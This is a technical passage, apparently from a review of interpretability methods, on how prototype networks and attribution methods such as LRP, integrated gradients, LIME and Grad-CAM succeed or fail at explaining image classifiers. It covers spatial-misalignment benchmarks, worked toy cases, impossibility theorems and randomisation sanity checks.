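A misplaced map can make a sound network look biased. Xu-Darme and colleagues counted a patch as background if less than 5 per cent of it overlapped the bird. By this measure, 35.4 per cent of ProtoTree's prototypes showed background with the enlarged grid, but only 0.5 per cent, a single prototype, with PRP. This casts some doubt on whether the branch that seemed to separate catbirds from terns by a green leaf really did so, because the leaf appeared in an enlarged map. The threshold is lenient, however, since a patch that is nine-tenths foliage would still count as bird. Even under PRP, 10 per cent of ProtoPNet's prototypes fell on the background with VGG-19.

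PRP uses the composite relevance rules, so Sixt and colleagues' objection to the alpha-beta rule may also apply to it. They argue that the details of a map hardly depend on where the relevance started. If this is true of PRP, two prototypes that match the same cell would get similar PRP maps even if they respond to different things.

*Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* tested PRP by adding slight random noise outside the highlighted region. If the map were complete, the noise would change very little. PRP fitted PIP-Net best and ProtoPool worst, and ProtoPNet's prototypes depended on wider areas than the maps showed.

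### Changing the pixels outside the box

Sacha, Jura and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretability Benchmark for Evaluating Spatial Misalignment of Prototypical Parts Explanations*, measure how far a match depends on pixels that the user never sees highlighted. They define the spatial misalignment of a prototype as

$$\Delta = \max_{\bar{x}} \lVert s(x) - s(\bar{x}) \rVert$$

where $s(x)$ is the prototype's grid of similarities for the photograph *x*, and $\bar{x}$ can be any image that differs from *x* only outside the highlighted region. If nothing outside that region matters, Δ is zero.

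Nobody can try every possible $\bar{x}$, so the benchmark searches for a damaging one. For each test photograph of a bird, it takes the prototype with the highest similarity and draws a box around the top 10 per cent of the pixels, compared with ProtoPNet's usual 5 per cent. It then changes the pixels outside the box in 40 small steps, using the gradient at each step to lower the prototype's similarity. It measures the damage in four ways: the relative drop in similarity, the shift of the box (one minus the ratio of the old and new boxes' overlap to their combined area), the number of prototypes from other classes that overtake the original one, and the loss of accuracy.

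| Model | Drop in similarity (%) | Shift of the box (%) | Prototypes that overtake | Accuracy before and after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ProtoPNet | 23.7 | 24.0 | 13.5 | 76.4, 68.2 |
| ProtoPool | 11.2 | 31.8 | 4.5 | 80.8, 76.0 |
| ProtoTree | 6.5 | 27.7 | 12.7 | 82.5, 70.4 |
| TesNet | 3.4 | 16.0 | 2.9 | 81.6, 75.8 |

These are deliberate attacks, and ordinary variation in the background would probably do less harm. Classifiers without prototypes are also vulnerable to such attacks. But the results show that a match can depend on parts of the image outside the box.

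The drop in similarity is hard to compare between models because they calculate similarity differently. ProtoPNet's formula is so steep near a perfect match that a tiny movement of the cell vector can lower the score by a third. TesNet, a variant of ProtoPNet, projects the cell vector onto the prototype instead of measuring a distance, and Sacha and colleagues suspect this is the main reason for its stability. Accuracy is easier to compare. ProtoTree's accuracy fell the most, by 12.1 points, although its similarities fell by only 6.5 per cent.

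The drop in similarity also depends on the convolutional layers. With VGG-16 instead of a 34-layer ResNet, ProtoPNet's similarity fell by only 7.0 per cent, probably because VGG-16 has smaller receptive fields. Photographs of cars showed the same problem as those of birds, with similarity falling by 28.4 per cent and accuracy falling from 88.1 to 78.1 per cent.

Sacha and colleagues propose two changes to training. The first passes each image through the network a second time with everything outside the highlighted region removed, and penalizes any difference between the two similarity grids. This lengthens training by about 40 per cent. The second covers random rectangles in half of the training images with grey or noise, which adds almost no training time.

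With both changes, ProtoPNet's similarity under attack fell by only 1.7 per cent, the box shifted by 8.5 per cent, and accuracy fell from 76.5 to 74.0 per cent. The random rectangles alone gave higher accuracy, 78.6 per cent before the attack and 77.0 after, but the box shifted by 16.7 per cent. The changes hardly helped ProtoPool, whose box still shifted by 30 per cent.

Newer models do better on some of these measures. When Janusz and colleagues tested ProtoQuant with a DeiT-Small transformer, the similarity fell by 0.07 per cent and accuracy by 0.35 points. Part of this stability may come from the softmax that turns ProtoQuant's similarities into probabilities, because a small change in the cell vector barely affects a probability that is already close to 1. The box still shifted by 20.3 per cent, which Janusz and colleagues attribute to how current methods draw it.

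InfoDisent showed the opposite pattern, as its box shifted by only 0.37 per cent but its accuracy fell by more than 16 points. A user who checked only whether the box stayed in place would have judged its explanations stable and missed that many of its answers had changed.

### Similar to the network, similar to people

Even a perfectly placed box doesn't explain why the two patches matched. Hoffmann, Fanconi and colleagues (2021), in *This Looks Like That... Does it?*, argue that people can understand a prototype explanation only if the network's measure of patch similarity matches their own. They tested ProtoPNet for patches that look alike to people but that the network scores as dissimilar, and for patches that look different but that it scores as similar.

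To find patches that match for the network but not for people, researchers added noise to correctly classified images of birds. The noise was too faint to see, changing no pixel value by more than 8 on the scale from 0 to 255, and they chose it so that a prototype would match a different part of the bird. In one case, a prototype of a head matched the bird's head before the change and its stomach afterward, with an even higher similarity. The network still classified the bird correctly, so its answer would not have alerted the user to the mismatch.

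Hoffmann and colleagues used adversarial noise to try to relocate any of the five best-matching prototypes in each of 200 photographs. They succeeded in 99.5 per cent of the photographs with an 18-layer ResNet and in 93 per cent with a 34-layer one. Training on images with such noise reduced the success rates to 34 and 27 per cent, but also lowered accuracy by about 20 points, from 79.6 to 58.8 per cent for the larger network. They concede that the attack's success is "not overly surprising", given how easily such noise can fool neural networks.

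Their other experiment needs no attacker. They compressed the training photographs of 100 of the 200 bird species as low-quality JPEG files, which leaves traces that people barely notice. A dataset could easily acquire such a pattern if its images came from several sources. The networks learned to use the compression as a shortcut, as the accuracies show:

| Convolutional layers | Test images compressed like the training images | Original test images |
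|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 80.2 | 44.8 |
| ResNet-34 | 82.1 | 46.1 |
| VGG-19 | 81.1 | 49.6 |

ProtoPNet's explanations did not reveal that it was using image compression as a shortcut. For a compressed photograph, it displayed a sensible part of the bird next to a matching prototype. When Hoffmann and colleagues replaced the photograph with the uncompressed version, which looks nearly the same, the similarity scores dropped sharply and different prototypes ranked highest. A more precise heatmap would not have helped, because compression affects the whole picture and a box around one part of the bird cannot show that compression mattered.

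The experiment exaggerates the effect compression would have in most datasets, because compression perfectly separated half of the species from the other half. The remedy also had much smaller drawbacks than the one for the faint noise. When Hoffmann and colleagues compressed random training images from all classes, accuracy on the original photographs returned to between 76 and 78 per cent, and the similarities became less erratic, though the effect did not disappear. But people can correct for compression only if they suspect it. On bird photographs, a viewer can at least notice an absurd match. Hoffmann and colleagues worry more about medical images, where people may be using the network to learn which patterns indicate a disease.

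### Hue, shape or texture

Nauta, Jutte and colleagues (2020) gave a partial answer a few months before this critique. Their paper, *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition*, adds a short list of numbers to each prototype, indicating how much its matches depend on hue, saturation, contrast, shape and texture. To get these numbers, they change one property of an image at a time. For instance, they shift its colours to change the hue, warp it along a wave to change shapes, and apply a noise filter to smooth away texture. They adjust the strength of the changes so that each moves the network's cell vectors by the same average distance.

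If prototype *j* has a similarity of $g_{jk}$ with image *k*, and $\hat{g}_{ijk}$ at the same cell after a change to property *i*, the importance of the property for this one match is $g_{jk} - \hat{g}_{ijk}$. The importance for the prototype in general is an average over the training images, in which images that match the prototype well count for more:

$$\phi_{ij} = \frac{\sum_k g_{jk} \, (g_{jk} - \hat{g}_{ijk})}{\sum_k g_{jk}}$$

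Without the weights, the many images that don't contain the part at all would pull every score towards zero.

The scores showed that some prototypes were easy to misread. One prototype showed red webbed feet, and a person might expect it to match other webbed feet. Its score was high for hue and low for shape, and its best matches from other species had red feet without webbing. Another showed a bird with a red eye, but hue mattered little, and its best matches were birds with dark and light stripes around the eye. Four prototypes of the white pelican looked much alike to a person, but one depended mostly on shape and contrast, two on hue and one on texture.

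Across all 2,000 prototypes, the importance of hue, shape and texture varied widely, while saturation and contrast had only a moderate influence. A user who sees only the patch therefore has to guess how much hue, shape and texture each matter to that prototype.

The method's image changes overlap, since smoothing away texture also softens shapes. The method also covers only the five properties that Nauta and colleagues thought of. In the compression experiment, the noise filter might have removed some of the JPEG traces and so produced a high score for texture, which a user would probably have taken to mean feathers. The evidence that the scores carry over to new images is also unconvincing as reported. Nauta and colleagues cite very small p-values from a t-test as a sign that scores from the training and test images do not differ, but small p-values normally indicate that they do.

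### One prototype, several parts

A prototype that matches a head in one photograph may match a wing in the next. *Comprehensive Evaluation of Prototype Neural Networks* measures how often this happens for ProtoPNet, ProtoPool and PIP-Net, all built on a 50-layer ResNet. The bird photographs are labelled with the positions of body parts. For the five best-matching prototypes in each test image, the researchers drew a box around the brightest 5 per cent of the PRP map and recorded which parts lay inside. A prototype is consistent if its box encloses the same parts from image to image.

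Consistency was low for all three models and only slightly better for PIP-Net. In a single image, a prototype often seemed to represent one thing, but across the test set it usually corresponded to several. The boxes depend on PRP, so some of the inconsistency may come from misplaced maps rather than mixed prototypes.

PIP-Net had scored much better when its developers measured purity, a related quantity calculated from only the ten training images closest to each prototype. The difference matters because users normally see close matches like these, which may all show a throat while weaker matches that also contribute to predictions show other parts.

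All three models were less accurate than in their original papers, by about 5 to 10 points on birds and cars. PIP-Net also had to use a 7 by 7 grid instead of its usual 28 by 28. Better-trained versions might be more consistent, but inconsistency could have gone unnoticed in the original papers because accuracy does not measure it.

Some prototypes represented the background. This was most common in ProtoPool, perhaps because its classes share prototypes and many species appear against the same foliage or sky. ProtoPNet's method for automatically removing background prototypes deleted about 108 of the 2,000 bird prototypes, but the remaining ones overlapped the background about as much as before. Accuracy also fell from 70.2 to 69.1 per cent, so some of the deleted prototypes had evidently helped to classify the birds.

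This is compatible with the finding that almost none of ProtoTree's prototypes lay on the background. Xu-Darme and colleagues checked whether a patch touched the bird at all, while the later study measured how much of the highlighted area lay outside the bird. A prototype for a wingtip against the sky touches the bird, but much of its highlighted area is sky.

### Several prototypes, one part

The opposite failure occurs when several prototypes of a class become identical or nearly identical. The projection stage can map two prototypes to the same training patch. Nauta and colleagues found that, of the 9,000 possible pairs of same-species prototypes in their ProtoPNet, 63 were identical and another 93 were nearly so. Identical prototypes have the same similarity to every image, so the explanation lists two pieces of evidence that are really one comparison counted twice.

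Exact duplicates are rare, but different prototypes can still respond to the same place. *Comprehensive Evaluation* measured the distance between the cells where an image's five best prototypes matched. In ProtoPNet and ProtoPool, these cells tended to be close together, and the prototype vectors were also similar. ProtoPNet also spread its explanations over many prototypes. On an average bird photograph, about 1,350 of its 2,000 prototypes had a similarity of at least a tenth of the highest, compared with 68 prototypes in PIP-Net.

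An orthogonality constraint pushes vectors towards right angles during training, which should make prototypes less alike. ProtoPool uses one to stop a class from filling two of its slots with the same prototype, but the best prototypes still matched in neighbouring cells. TesNet applies such a constraint to the prototypes themselves. When Sacha and colleagues trained TesNet without it, the similarity fell by 2.2 per cent under attack, compared with 3.4 per cent with it, so the constraint was not what kept TesNet's matches stable. They did not measure whether it helped the prototypes to represent different parts.

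PIP-Net separates its prototypes better because the softmax makes them compete for each cell. Its best prototypes matched almost perfectly distinct cells. But its low consistency shows that even when prototypes match different places from each other within every image, the part each one matches can still change from one image to the next.

ProtoMask (2025) limits which pixels a match can depend on before the image reaches the classifier. A segmentation network outlines regions of the photograph, and the classifier receives a separate crop of each one. A match in one crop therefore cannot depend on pixels outside it. No method of drawing boxes after classification can guarantee this. However, the result depends on the segmentation, as it does with LIME's superpixels, and the crop does not show whether colour, shape or a compression artefact produced the match.

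## Four hard cases on which the methods disagree

Two heatmaps of the same prediction often differ even when both are correct. Sarpong and Commey cite a comparison of six attribution methods on four tasks, in which the median rank correlation between explanations of the same prediction was below 0.5. Such disagreement is hard to interpret on a real network because nobody knows the right answer. But if the score is a one-line formula, a reader can see what the network does and work out each method's result by hand.

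In the first two cases, *a* and *b* are regions of a photograph. Each is 1 when visible and 0 when covered. Methods that need a baseline or a fill-in value use 0.

### Redundant evidence

Let the score be min(*a* + *b*, 1), with both regions visible. As in the example of the greyhound's ears, here scaled to a score of 1, the gradient is zero for both regions, and covering either one alone doesn't change the score.

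Integrated gradients gradually reveals both regions at the same rate. The score rises until both are half visible and then stays constant, so each region gets 0.5. Shapley values give the same split, and so does LIME if it weights all four combinations of visible and covered regions equally.

For layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), the answer depends on how the network computes the score. One way is

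$$\mathrm{ReLU}(a + b) - \mathrm{ReLU}(a + b - 1)$$

The two neurons have activations of 2 and 1, and the basic rule gives them relevances of 2 and −1. The first neuron passes 1 to each region, and the second passes −1 to each region and +1 to its constant. The regions' relevances cancel, so both end up with zero and the constant receives the entire score. The z-plus rule ignores the second neuron and gives each region 0.5.

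The same function can also be written as 1 − ReLU(1 − *a* − *b*). With both regions visible, the neuron is inactive and the whole score comes from the constant 1, so z-plus assigns no relevance to either region. Two networks with identical outputs therefore get different maps. Sarpong and Commey list implementation invariance, which requires such networks to get the same map, among the standard requirements for attribution methods. Gradients and integrated gradients meet this requirement because they depend only on the function.

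### Jointly needed evidence

If the score is instead *a* · *b*, it is 1 only when both regions are visible. In that case, the gradient is 1 for each region, and covering either one lowers the score by 1. With either method, the two values add up to 2 although the score is only 1, because covering either region removes the whole score.

Integrated gradients, Shapley values and equally weighted LIME again give each region 0.5. A user who sees only these numbers cannot tell whether one region would be enough or both are necessary.

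This happens because these methods split interactions evenly. When each region is either fully visible or fully covered, min(*a* + *b*, 1) equals *a* + *b* − *ab*. Each region contributes 1 by itself and receives half of the interaction of −1, so its score is 0.5. In the product, neither region contributes anything by itself, and each receives half of an interaction of +1, which is also 0.5.

*From Shapley Values to Generalized Additive Models and back* (2022) describes *n*-Shapley values, an extension that lists interactions separately and would distinguish the two cases. Jessica Hullman (2023) explains in *Explainable AI works but only when we don't need it* that the description is faithful only if it includes interactions as large as the largest in the model. A photograph with 60 superpixels has 1,770 pairs and 34,220 triples, and a deep network may use much larger combinations.

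LRP works on networks, so the product has to be written as one. ReLU(*a* + *b* − 1) gives the same score as the product for all four combinations of *a* and *b*. On this network, the basic rule assigns 1 to each region and −1 to the constant, while z-plus assigns 0.5 to each region, so only the basic rule separates the two cases.

LIME's usual proximity weights shift both results, by an amount that depends on the rest of the photograph. These are the coefficients that follow from the formulas of Garreau and Mardaoui with the default kernel:

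| Superpixels in the photograph | Redundant evidence | Jointly needed evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.001 each | 0.999 each |
| 60 | 0.49 each | 0.51 each |

With only two superpixels, the copy with both covered has a weight of about 0.0003, so it has almost no effect on LIME's result, which is close to that of covering one region at a time. With 58 more superpixels that don't affect the score, covering both regions barely changes how close a copy is to the original, so the weights hardly matter. LIME's results are then nearly the same for opposite kinds of evidence.

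### Two patches in Grad-CAM and ProtoPNet

Suppose Grad-CAM's grid has two cells and one feature map, with an activation of 1 in each cell. If the next layers compute the redundant score from these activations, the gradients are zero and the saliency map is blank. If they compute the product, both gradients are 1 and both cells are bright.

A ResNet cannot do either calculation after its last grid, because only averaging and a weighted sum follow. The network has to combine the evidence earlier. Grad-CAM then highlights the cell that holds the result, which may lie over the greyhound's forehead rather than its ears.

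ProtoPNet computes its own kind of score, so these functions cannot be given to it directly, but redundancy arises in it naturally. If two identical patches both match a prototype with a similarity of 6, the heatmap shows two equally bright spots, but the 6 enters the logit only once.

ProtoPNet has a different problem when two patches count as evidence only together. It can only add its prototypes' similarities, not multiply them, so the convolutional layers have to detect the combination in a single cell whose receptive field includes both patches. The map then has one bright spot, although both patches matter.

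### Evidence from absence

A handwritten 3 differs from an 8 partly in the strokes it lacks. Samek, Binder and colleagues (2016), in *Evaluating the Visualization of What a Deep Neural Network Has Learned*, use this difference to show why outlining the object is not enough. A map that highlights the whole 3 does not explain why the digit is a 3 rather than an 8, because an 8 could contain the same strokes. Their example of a good map marks both the horizontal bar and the missing stroke on the left as evidence.

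Let *c* be the brightness of a pixel where an 8 would have its extra stroke, and let the score for "3" be 1 − *c*. The pixel is black, so *c* = 0 and the score is 1. The gradient is −1, which correctly indicates that brightening the pixel would lower the score.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients with a black baseline assign zero to every black pixel, including those in the gap. With a white baseline, integrated gradients assigns 1 to the gap but zero to the digit's white strokes. The two LRP rules that Samek and colleagues describe also assign no relevance to a pixel with the value 0. LRP can highlight the gap only if black has a different numerical value or the lowest layer uses a different rule, such as the flat rule.

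Removal fails in the same way if the fill-in is black, since covering a black gap with black leaves the image unchanged. Garreau and Mardaoui show this with a digit and a linear model whose largest weights lie in the lower right corner. The superpixel there was entirely black, and LIME gave it a coefficient of zero. LIME's default fill, the superpixel's mean colour, is also black in such a gap. Grey would lower the score from 1 to 0.5, but only because it adds a stroke at half brightness.

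The conditional value function, one of the definitions of a missing feature that Sarpong and Commey compare, gives a more principled fill. It averages the score over the images that agree with the visible part. If half of the digits with these visible strokes are 8s, the expected brightness of the hidden pixel is 0.5 and the gap gets an attribution of 0.5. This matches the intuition that a gap is informative because a stroke might have been there. Such averages are hard to estimate for images with thousands of pixels.

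Grad-CAM's map depends on what the network's filters detect. If a filter responds to the dark gap, it is active there, and the map can highlight the gap. Another network might instead have a filter for the missing stroke, with a negative weight for "3". That filter is inactive in the gap, so the map stays dark there, even though the two networks give the same score.

ProtoPNet can store a training-image patch that contains the gap. Its map would then highlight the right place, but the user would still have to guess that the gap mattered. ProtoTree can use the absence of a prototype as evidence, but an absent prototype has no location to highlight.

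### A property of the whole image

Ribeiro and colleagues concede that LIME cannot explain a model that calls sepia-toned photographs "retro", since the presence or absence of superpixels does not describe a tint. Suppose a fully sepia photograph has 60 regions of equal size, and the model's score is their average tint, which is 1. Gradients, integrated gradients, Shapley values and LRP all give every region 1/60. LIME does too if it replaces regions with neutral grey. By default, however, it fills each region with that region's mean colour, which is just as sepia, so every region gets zero.

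An even map is correct here because every region contributes equally, but it doesn't show that the network is responding to sepia. A network that responded to average brightness could produce the same map. If half the usual tint were enough for the full score, the evidence would also be redundant, and covering any single region would not change the score. The JPEG compression that misled ProtoPNet's users is a real example of a property spread across the whole image.

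Someone who suspects that the tint affects the classifier's output can easily test this directly by converting the photograph to neutral colours and running the classifier again. The hue scores that Nauta and colleagues assign to prototypes work similarly.

The table collects the answers for all four cases, with 0 as the baseline or fill-in value throughout.

| Method | Redundant: min(*a* + *b*, 1) | Jointly needed: *a* · *b* | Missing stroke: 1 − *c* | Sepia: average of 60 regions |
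|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0 each | 1 each | −1 | 1/60 each |
| Covering one region | 0 each | 1 each | 0 | 1/60 each |
| LRP, basic rule | 0 each | 1 each | 0 | 1/60 each |
| LRP, z-plus rule | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0 | 1/60 each |
| Integrated gradients | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0 | 1/60 each |
| Shapley values | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0 | 1/60 each |
| LIME, equal weights | 0.5 each | 0.5 each | 0 | 1/60 each |
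| Grad-CAM | Blank | Both cells bright | Depends on the filters | All cells equal |
| ProtoPNet | Both patches bright, one counts | One cell bright | Bright if a stored gap matches | All cells bright, one counts |

### The impossibility theorem

Redundant and jointly needed evidence can receive the same attributions even though the network behaves in opposite ways in the two cases. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau and colleagues (2022) prove a much more general result of this kind for every method that is both complete and linear, including integrated gradients and Shapley values. Linear here means that if the score is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature's attribution depends only on its own function.

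Suppose a user wants to know whether a network has some property near a given photograph, such as a score that falls when a certain pixel gets slightly darker. The user looks at the attributions and answers yes or no by any rule they like. Let $H_1$ be the set of networks with the property and $H_0$ the set of networks without it. The theorem states that

$$\inf_{f \in H_1} P(\text{yes}) + \inf_{f \in H_0} P(\text{no}) \le 1$$

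The two terms are the rule's chances of being right about the hardest network of each kind. They add up to 2 for a perfect rule and 1 for a coin toss, so no rule based on the attributions has a better guarantee than guessing.

The theorem has two main conditions. First, the question must concern behaviour near the photograph, while the attribution also depends on the baseline, which is further away. Second, the class of possible networks must include ones that combine any behaviour near the photograph with a suitable adjustment elsewhere. ReLU networks easily meet this second condition.

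An example with a single pixel shows why the theorem holds. The pixel's value is 1 in the photograph and 0 in the baseline. By completeness, its attribution must equal the score at 1 minus the score at 0. The score of each of the three networks below is linear between the listed points, so ReLUs can compute it.

| Score at pixel values 0, 0.5 and 1 | Attribution | Effect of darkening the pixel slightly |
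|---|---|---|
| 0, 1, 1 | 1 | None |
| 0, 0.5, 1 | 1 | Score falls |
| 0, 2, 1 | 1 | Score rises |

Any rule that uses only the attribution must give the same answer for all three networks. With many pixels, we can add such functions together, and by linearity each pixel keeps the attribution it had by itself.

The same argument applies to other practical questions, such as whether a network ignores a spurious feature like a watermark, or which change to the input would lead to a different decision (recourse). An attribution near zero does not guarantee that the network ignores the watermark.

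This worst-case result shows that misleading networks exist. It doesn't show that training usually produces them, so a method could still be informative about most networks people use. But every method that Bilodeau and colleagues tested on image classifiers did about as well as random guessing.

### What escapes the theorem

The plain gradient is not complete, and it measures the effect of very small changes exactly. It would distinguish the three networks in the table, but it does not measure the effect of larger changes. The problem also does not arise for linear models, because their slope is the same everywhere, so dividing a pixel's attribution by its distance from the baseline gives the effect of any change to that pixel.

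The most useful alternative is to query the model repeatedly. Bilodeau and colleagues find that once the user has defined the task, running the model on relevant inputs can outperform many complex attribution methods. For the greyhound, covering the left ear, the right ear and then both takes three extra runs and shows whether the ears are redundant. The number of runs grows quickly if the user does not know which regions to test, and the results still depend on what is used to fill the covered regions.

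The theorem applies only to complete methods, which excludes LIME, Grad-CAM and some LRP rules. For example, when a score of 1 requires three superpixels at once, LIME's coefficients with a wide kernel add up to 0.75. Being excluded does not make these methods more informative.

### Replies and related results

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, do not dispute the theorem but question the requirements that methods are supposed to meet. They consider attributions that are complete and linear and that give zero to any feature that never affects the output. For a smooth score, they show that every such method equals the gradient times the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder. If small changes to the model cause only limited changes in the attributions, the size of the remainder is at most

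$$\frac{L d}{2} M$$

where *d* is the number of features, *M* the greatest curvature of the score, and *L* the limit on how strongly the attributions react to changes in the model. The standard requirements therefore leave little freedom when the score is nearly linear. For a photograph with 150,528 input numbers, however, the bound is very loose unless the curvature is tiny.

Taimeskhanov and Garreau keep only linearity. They define attributions for very simple functions, which equal 1 inside a box and 0 outside, and build up other scores from these. For two features, one version of their method gives the first feature

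$$\int_0^1 f(x_1, y) \, dy$$

This is the average score when the first feature keeps its value and the other takes every value from 0 to 1. It gives each region 1 for redundant evidence and 0.5 for jointly needed evidence, so it separates the two cases, which integrated gradients does not. But dropping a requirement creates a new ambiguity, because each region also gets 1 in a network whose score is always 1, even though neither region affects the score.

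They also show that any linear attribution that changes continuously with the model is a weighted sum of the model's scores over possible images. Many different networks can have the same weighted sum, so dropping completeness does not solve the problem.

Fokkema and colleagues (2023) prove a related result about recourse. No single attribution method can always point towards a change that would alter the decision and also be robust, meaning that similar inputs get similar attributions. For example, a network might accept an image if its brightness is below −1 or above 1. At −0.5 the attribution should point down, and at 0.5 it should point up. If it changes smoothly, it must be zero somewhere in between, where it gives no direction. One solution is to return a set of attributions, which could include both directions.

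Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva (2024), in *SHAP scores fail pervasively even when Lipschitz succeeds*, respond to the complaint that earlier examples of misleading Shapley-based scores were artificial. They find that the scores can also mislead for models whose output changes only gradually with the input. In *The Explanation Game* (2025), they argue that the problem is how people apply Shapley values to models, and they propose a new definition of the scores.

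Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024), in *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, doubt that a better formula for "importance" would resolve such disagreements. They compare explanations to statistics such as the mean, which summarise something complicated and are useful only if people know which question they answer. Mathematicians' different definitions of computability turned out to be equivalent, which suggested that they had captured the right idea. Attribution methods, by contrast, give very different results, so they cannot all be measuring the same intuitive notion. Bordt and colleagues prefer explanations that answer a clear question, such as what would have to change for the prediction to be different.

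Christoph Molnar takes a more tolerant view in the Mindful Modeler newsletter's *Should we stop interpreting ML models because XAI methods are imperfect?* Molnar accepts objections such as the lack of a perfect attribution method, but mostly as guidance for research. He rejects the "explainability perfectionism" that would forbid using the methods until researchers have settled what these measure. The four cases partly support this position, because most of the numbers in the table are correct answers to definite questions.

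## Tests of faithfulness that scramble the model or delete pixels

Real networks have no simple formula to check a heatmap against, so researchers test what should follow if the map is faithful. Replacing the learned weights with random numbers should change a map that reflects what the network has learned. Removing the pixels that the map ranks as most important should also lower the network's score quickly.

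### Random weights and random labels

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) replaced a network's trained weights with random ones layer by layer, starting at the layer that computes the logits and moving down towards the pixels. They recomputed the heatmap after each step, which took 17 steps for Inception v3. In a variant, they randomised only one layer at a time and kept the trained weights in the others.

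They also randomised the data by shuffling the labels of the training images, then trained a new network until it reproduced more than 95 per cent of the shuffled labels. It could do this only by memorising them, so its accuracy on new images was no better than guessing. Suppose the images are medical scans labelled with diagnoses. If a method produces the same heatmap whether the network learned the correct diagnoses or shuffled ones, that heatmap cannot explain how the scan relates to the diagnosis.

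The plain gradient and Grad-CAM passed, because their maps changed in both tests. Guided Backpropagation failed, and so did Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from Guided Backpropagation. Their maps looked almost the same no matter how many layers had random weights.

Gradient times input and integrated gradients had mixed results. The rank correlation between their signed attributions and the original ones fell to about zero as soon as the top layers were randomized. But the maps still looked similar, and the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had been randomized. Both methods multiply by the pixel values, so the image remains visible in the map even when the gradients are random. This effect is strongest for digits on a black background.

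Grad-CAM's pass was not clear-cut either. When Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from before and after randomisation on ImageNet, one of their measures, structural similarity, was about as high for Grad-CAM as for Guided Backpropagation.

An edge detector marks sharp changes in brightness without using a neural network, yet its pictures resemble some heatmaps. Adebayo and colleagues traced the resemblance to convolution. In a network with one random 3 by 3 filter, a pixel's gradient depends only on which of the surrounding ReLUs are active. In a smooth area, the pattern of active ReLUs is the same everywhere, so the gradient is constant. The pattern changes at an edge, so the edge appears on the gradient map even though the network is untrained.

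*Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) repeated the weight test and found that maps from DeepLIFT and from all the methods that leave the gradients unmodified change when the weights are randomized. This fits the rank-1 theorem of Sixt and colleagues, which explains why maps from rules such as z-plus can be insensitive to the upper layers.

### Noisy maps and surviving structure

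In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) argue against ranking methods by how much their maps change in the weight test. (Binder also helped introduce LRP, which tends to do badly in such rankings.) On 1,000 ImageNet photographs, they replaced the 30 highest-rated squares of each image with blurred copies. The network's score fell considerably faster when maps from Guided Backpropagation and several versions of LRP determined the squares than when maps from the gradient, gradient times input or integrated gradients did. The weight test had ranked these methods in the opposite order.

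One reason is the measure of similarity. Structural similarity compares two maps *A* and *B* patch by patch, and one of its factors is

$$\frac{2\sigma_{AB} + C_2}{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2 + C_2}$$

Here $\sigma_{AB}$ is the covariance of the two patches, $\sigma_A^2$ and $\sigma_B^2$ are their variances, and $C_2$ is a small constant. The factor is 1 for identical patches and close to zero for two patches of unrelated noise, because their covariance is zero. A method that drew random dots would therefore get an almost perfect score, and raw gradients also score better for this reason, since they resemble noise in deep networks.

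Another reason is that a network with random upper layers keeps much of its old structure. If the lower layers do not respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no change above them can make the lake affect the output. Large activations also tend to stay influential. Suppose one group of neurons has activations at least five times as large as those of another group of the same size, and random weights with mean zero connect both groups to the next layer. When the larger activations make a positive contribution, the smaller ones contribute as much or more at most about 6 per cent of the time.

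In a ResNet, skip connections preserve even more, because they copy a layer's input past the layer and add it to the output. When Binder and colleagues randomised one late layer of a 34-layer ResNet, the new logits still correlated with the old ones. A faithful map should therefore not have changed much, and the LRP maps hardly changed.

Binder and colleagues accept the randomisation test as a way to check whether the weights affect a map at all, but not as a way to rank the methods that pass. That seems right, but the worst failures remain. Structure that survives randomisation can explain why a map stays partly the same, but not why the z-plus rule produces the same map for a cat and a spaniel in a fully trained network.

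### The choice of task

Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, object that the result depends on the images. Each image in the MNIST dataset contains only a digit. A correct map for the trained network highlights the digit, and the map for a random network may do the same because there is nothing else to highlight. In that case, the similarity between the maps can't be used to judge the method.

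They therefore invented tasks in which the correct map should differ from that of a random network. In one, they deleted the bottom half of some digits and trained a network to detect the deletion. On complete digits, this network's Guided Backpropagation maps clearly differed from a random network's.

In another task, each image combined two photographs, one from a set of five classes that included acorn and espresso, and one from a second set of five that included wok and baboon. The label depended only on the photograph from the first set. An 18-layer ResNet trained on this task reached about 77 per cent accuracy. For an image containing espresso, its Guided Backpropagation map highlighted only the espresso, while the map for a random network highlighted both photographs. The plain gradient also passed this test, so the result is no reason to prefer Guided Backpropagation.

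Yona and Greenfeld present these results as example pictures, which show that training can affect Guided Backpropagation but not how reliably it does. The results are also compatible with the partial reconstruction that Nie and colleagues described. Training on pairs can produce filters that don't respond to baboons, but the map might still not distinguish "espresso" from "acorn".

*Evaluating feature attribution methods in the image domain* (Gevaert, Rousseau and colleagues, 2024) confirmed on a larger scale that the results of the weight test depend on the task. They varied considerably across the paper's eight datasets.

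### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion curve tracks the probability of a class while one removes pixels from the photograph, beginning with those the heatmap rates highest. An insertion curve starts from a blank image and adds the pixels in the same order. Let $x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}$ be the photograph without its *k* top-rated pixels, $x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}$ the blank image with only those *k* pixels added, and *N* the number of pixels. Schinagl, Fruhwirth-Reisinger and colleagues (2026), in *Learn to Rank*, write the areas under the two curves as

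$$\text{deletion} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_c\big(x_{\text{del}}^{(k)}\big), \qquad \text{insertion} = \frac{1}{N} \sum_{k=1}^{N} p_c\big(x_{\text{ins}}^{(k)}\big)$$

A good map has a small deletion area and a large insertion area.

Suppose the greyhound photograph has four regions: head, body, book and grass. The probability of "greyhound" is 0.9 if both head and body are visible, 0.5 with the head alone, 0.4 with the body alone and 0 with neither. The book and the grass have no effect.

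| Order of importance on the map | Probabilities during deletion | Deletion area | Probabilities during insertion | Insertion area |
|---|---|---|---|---|
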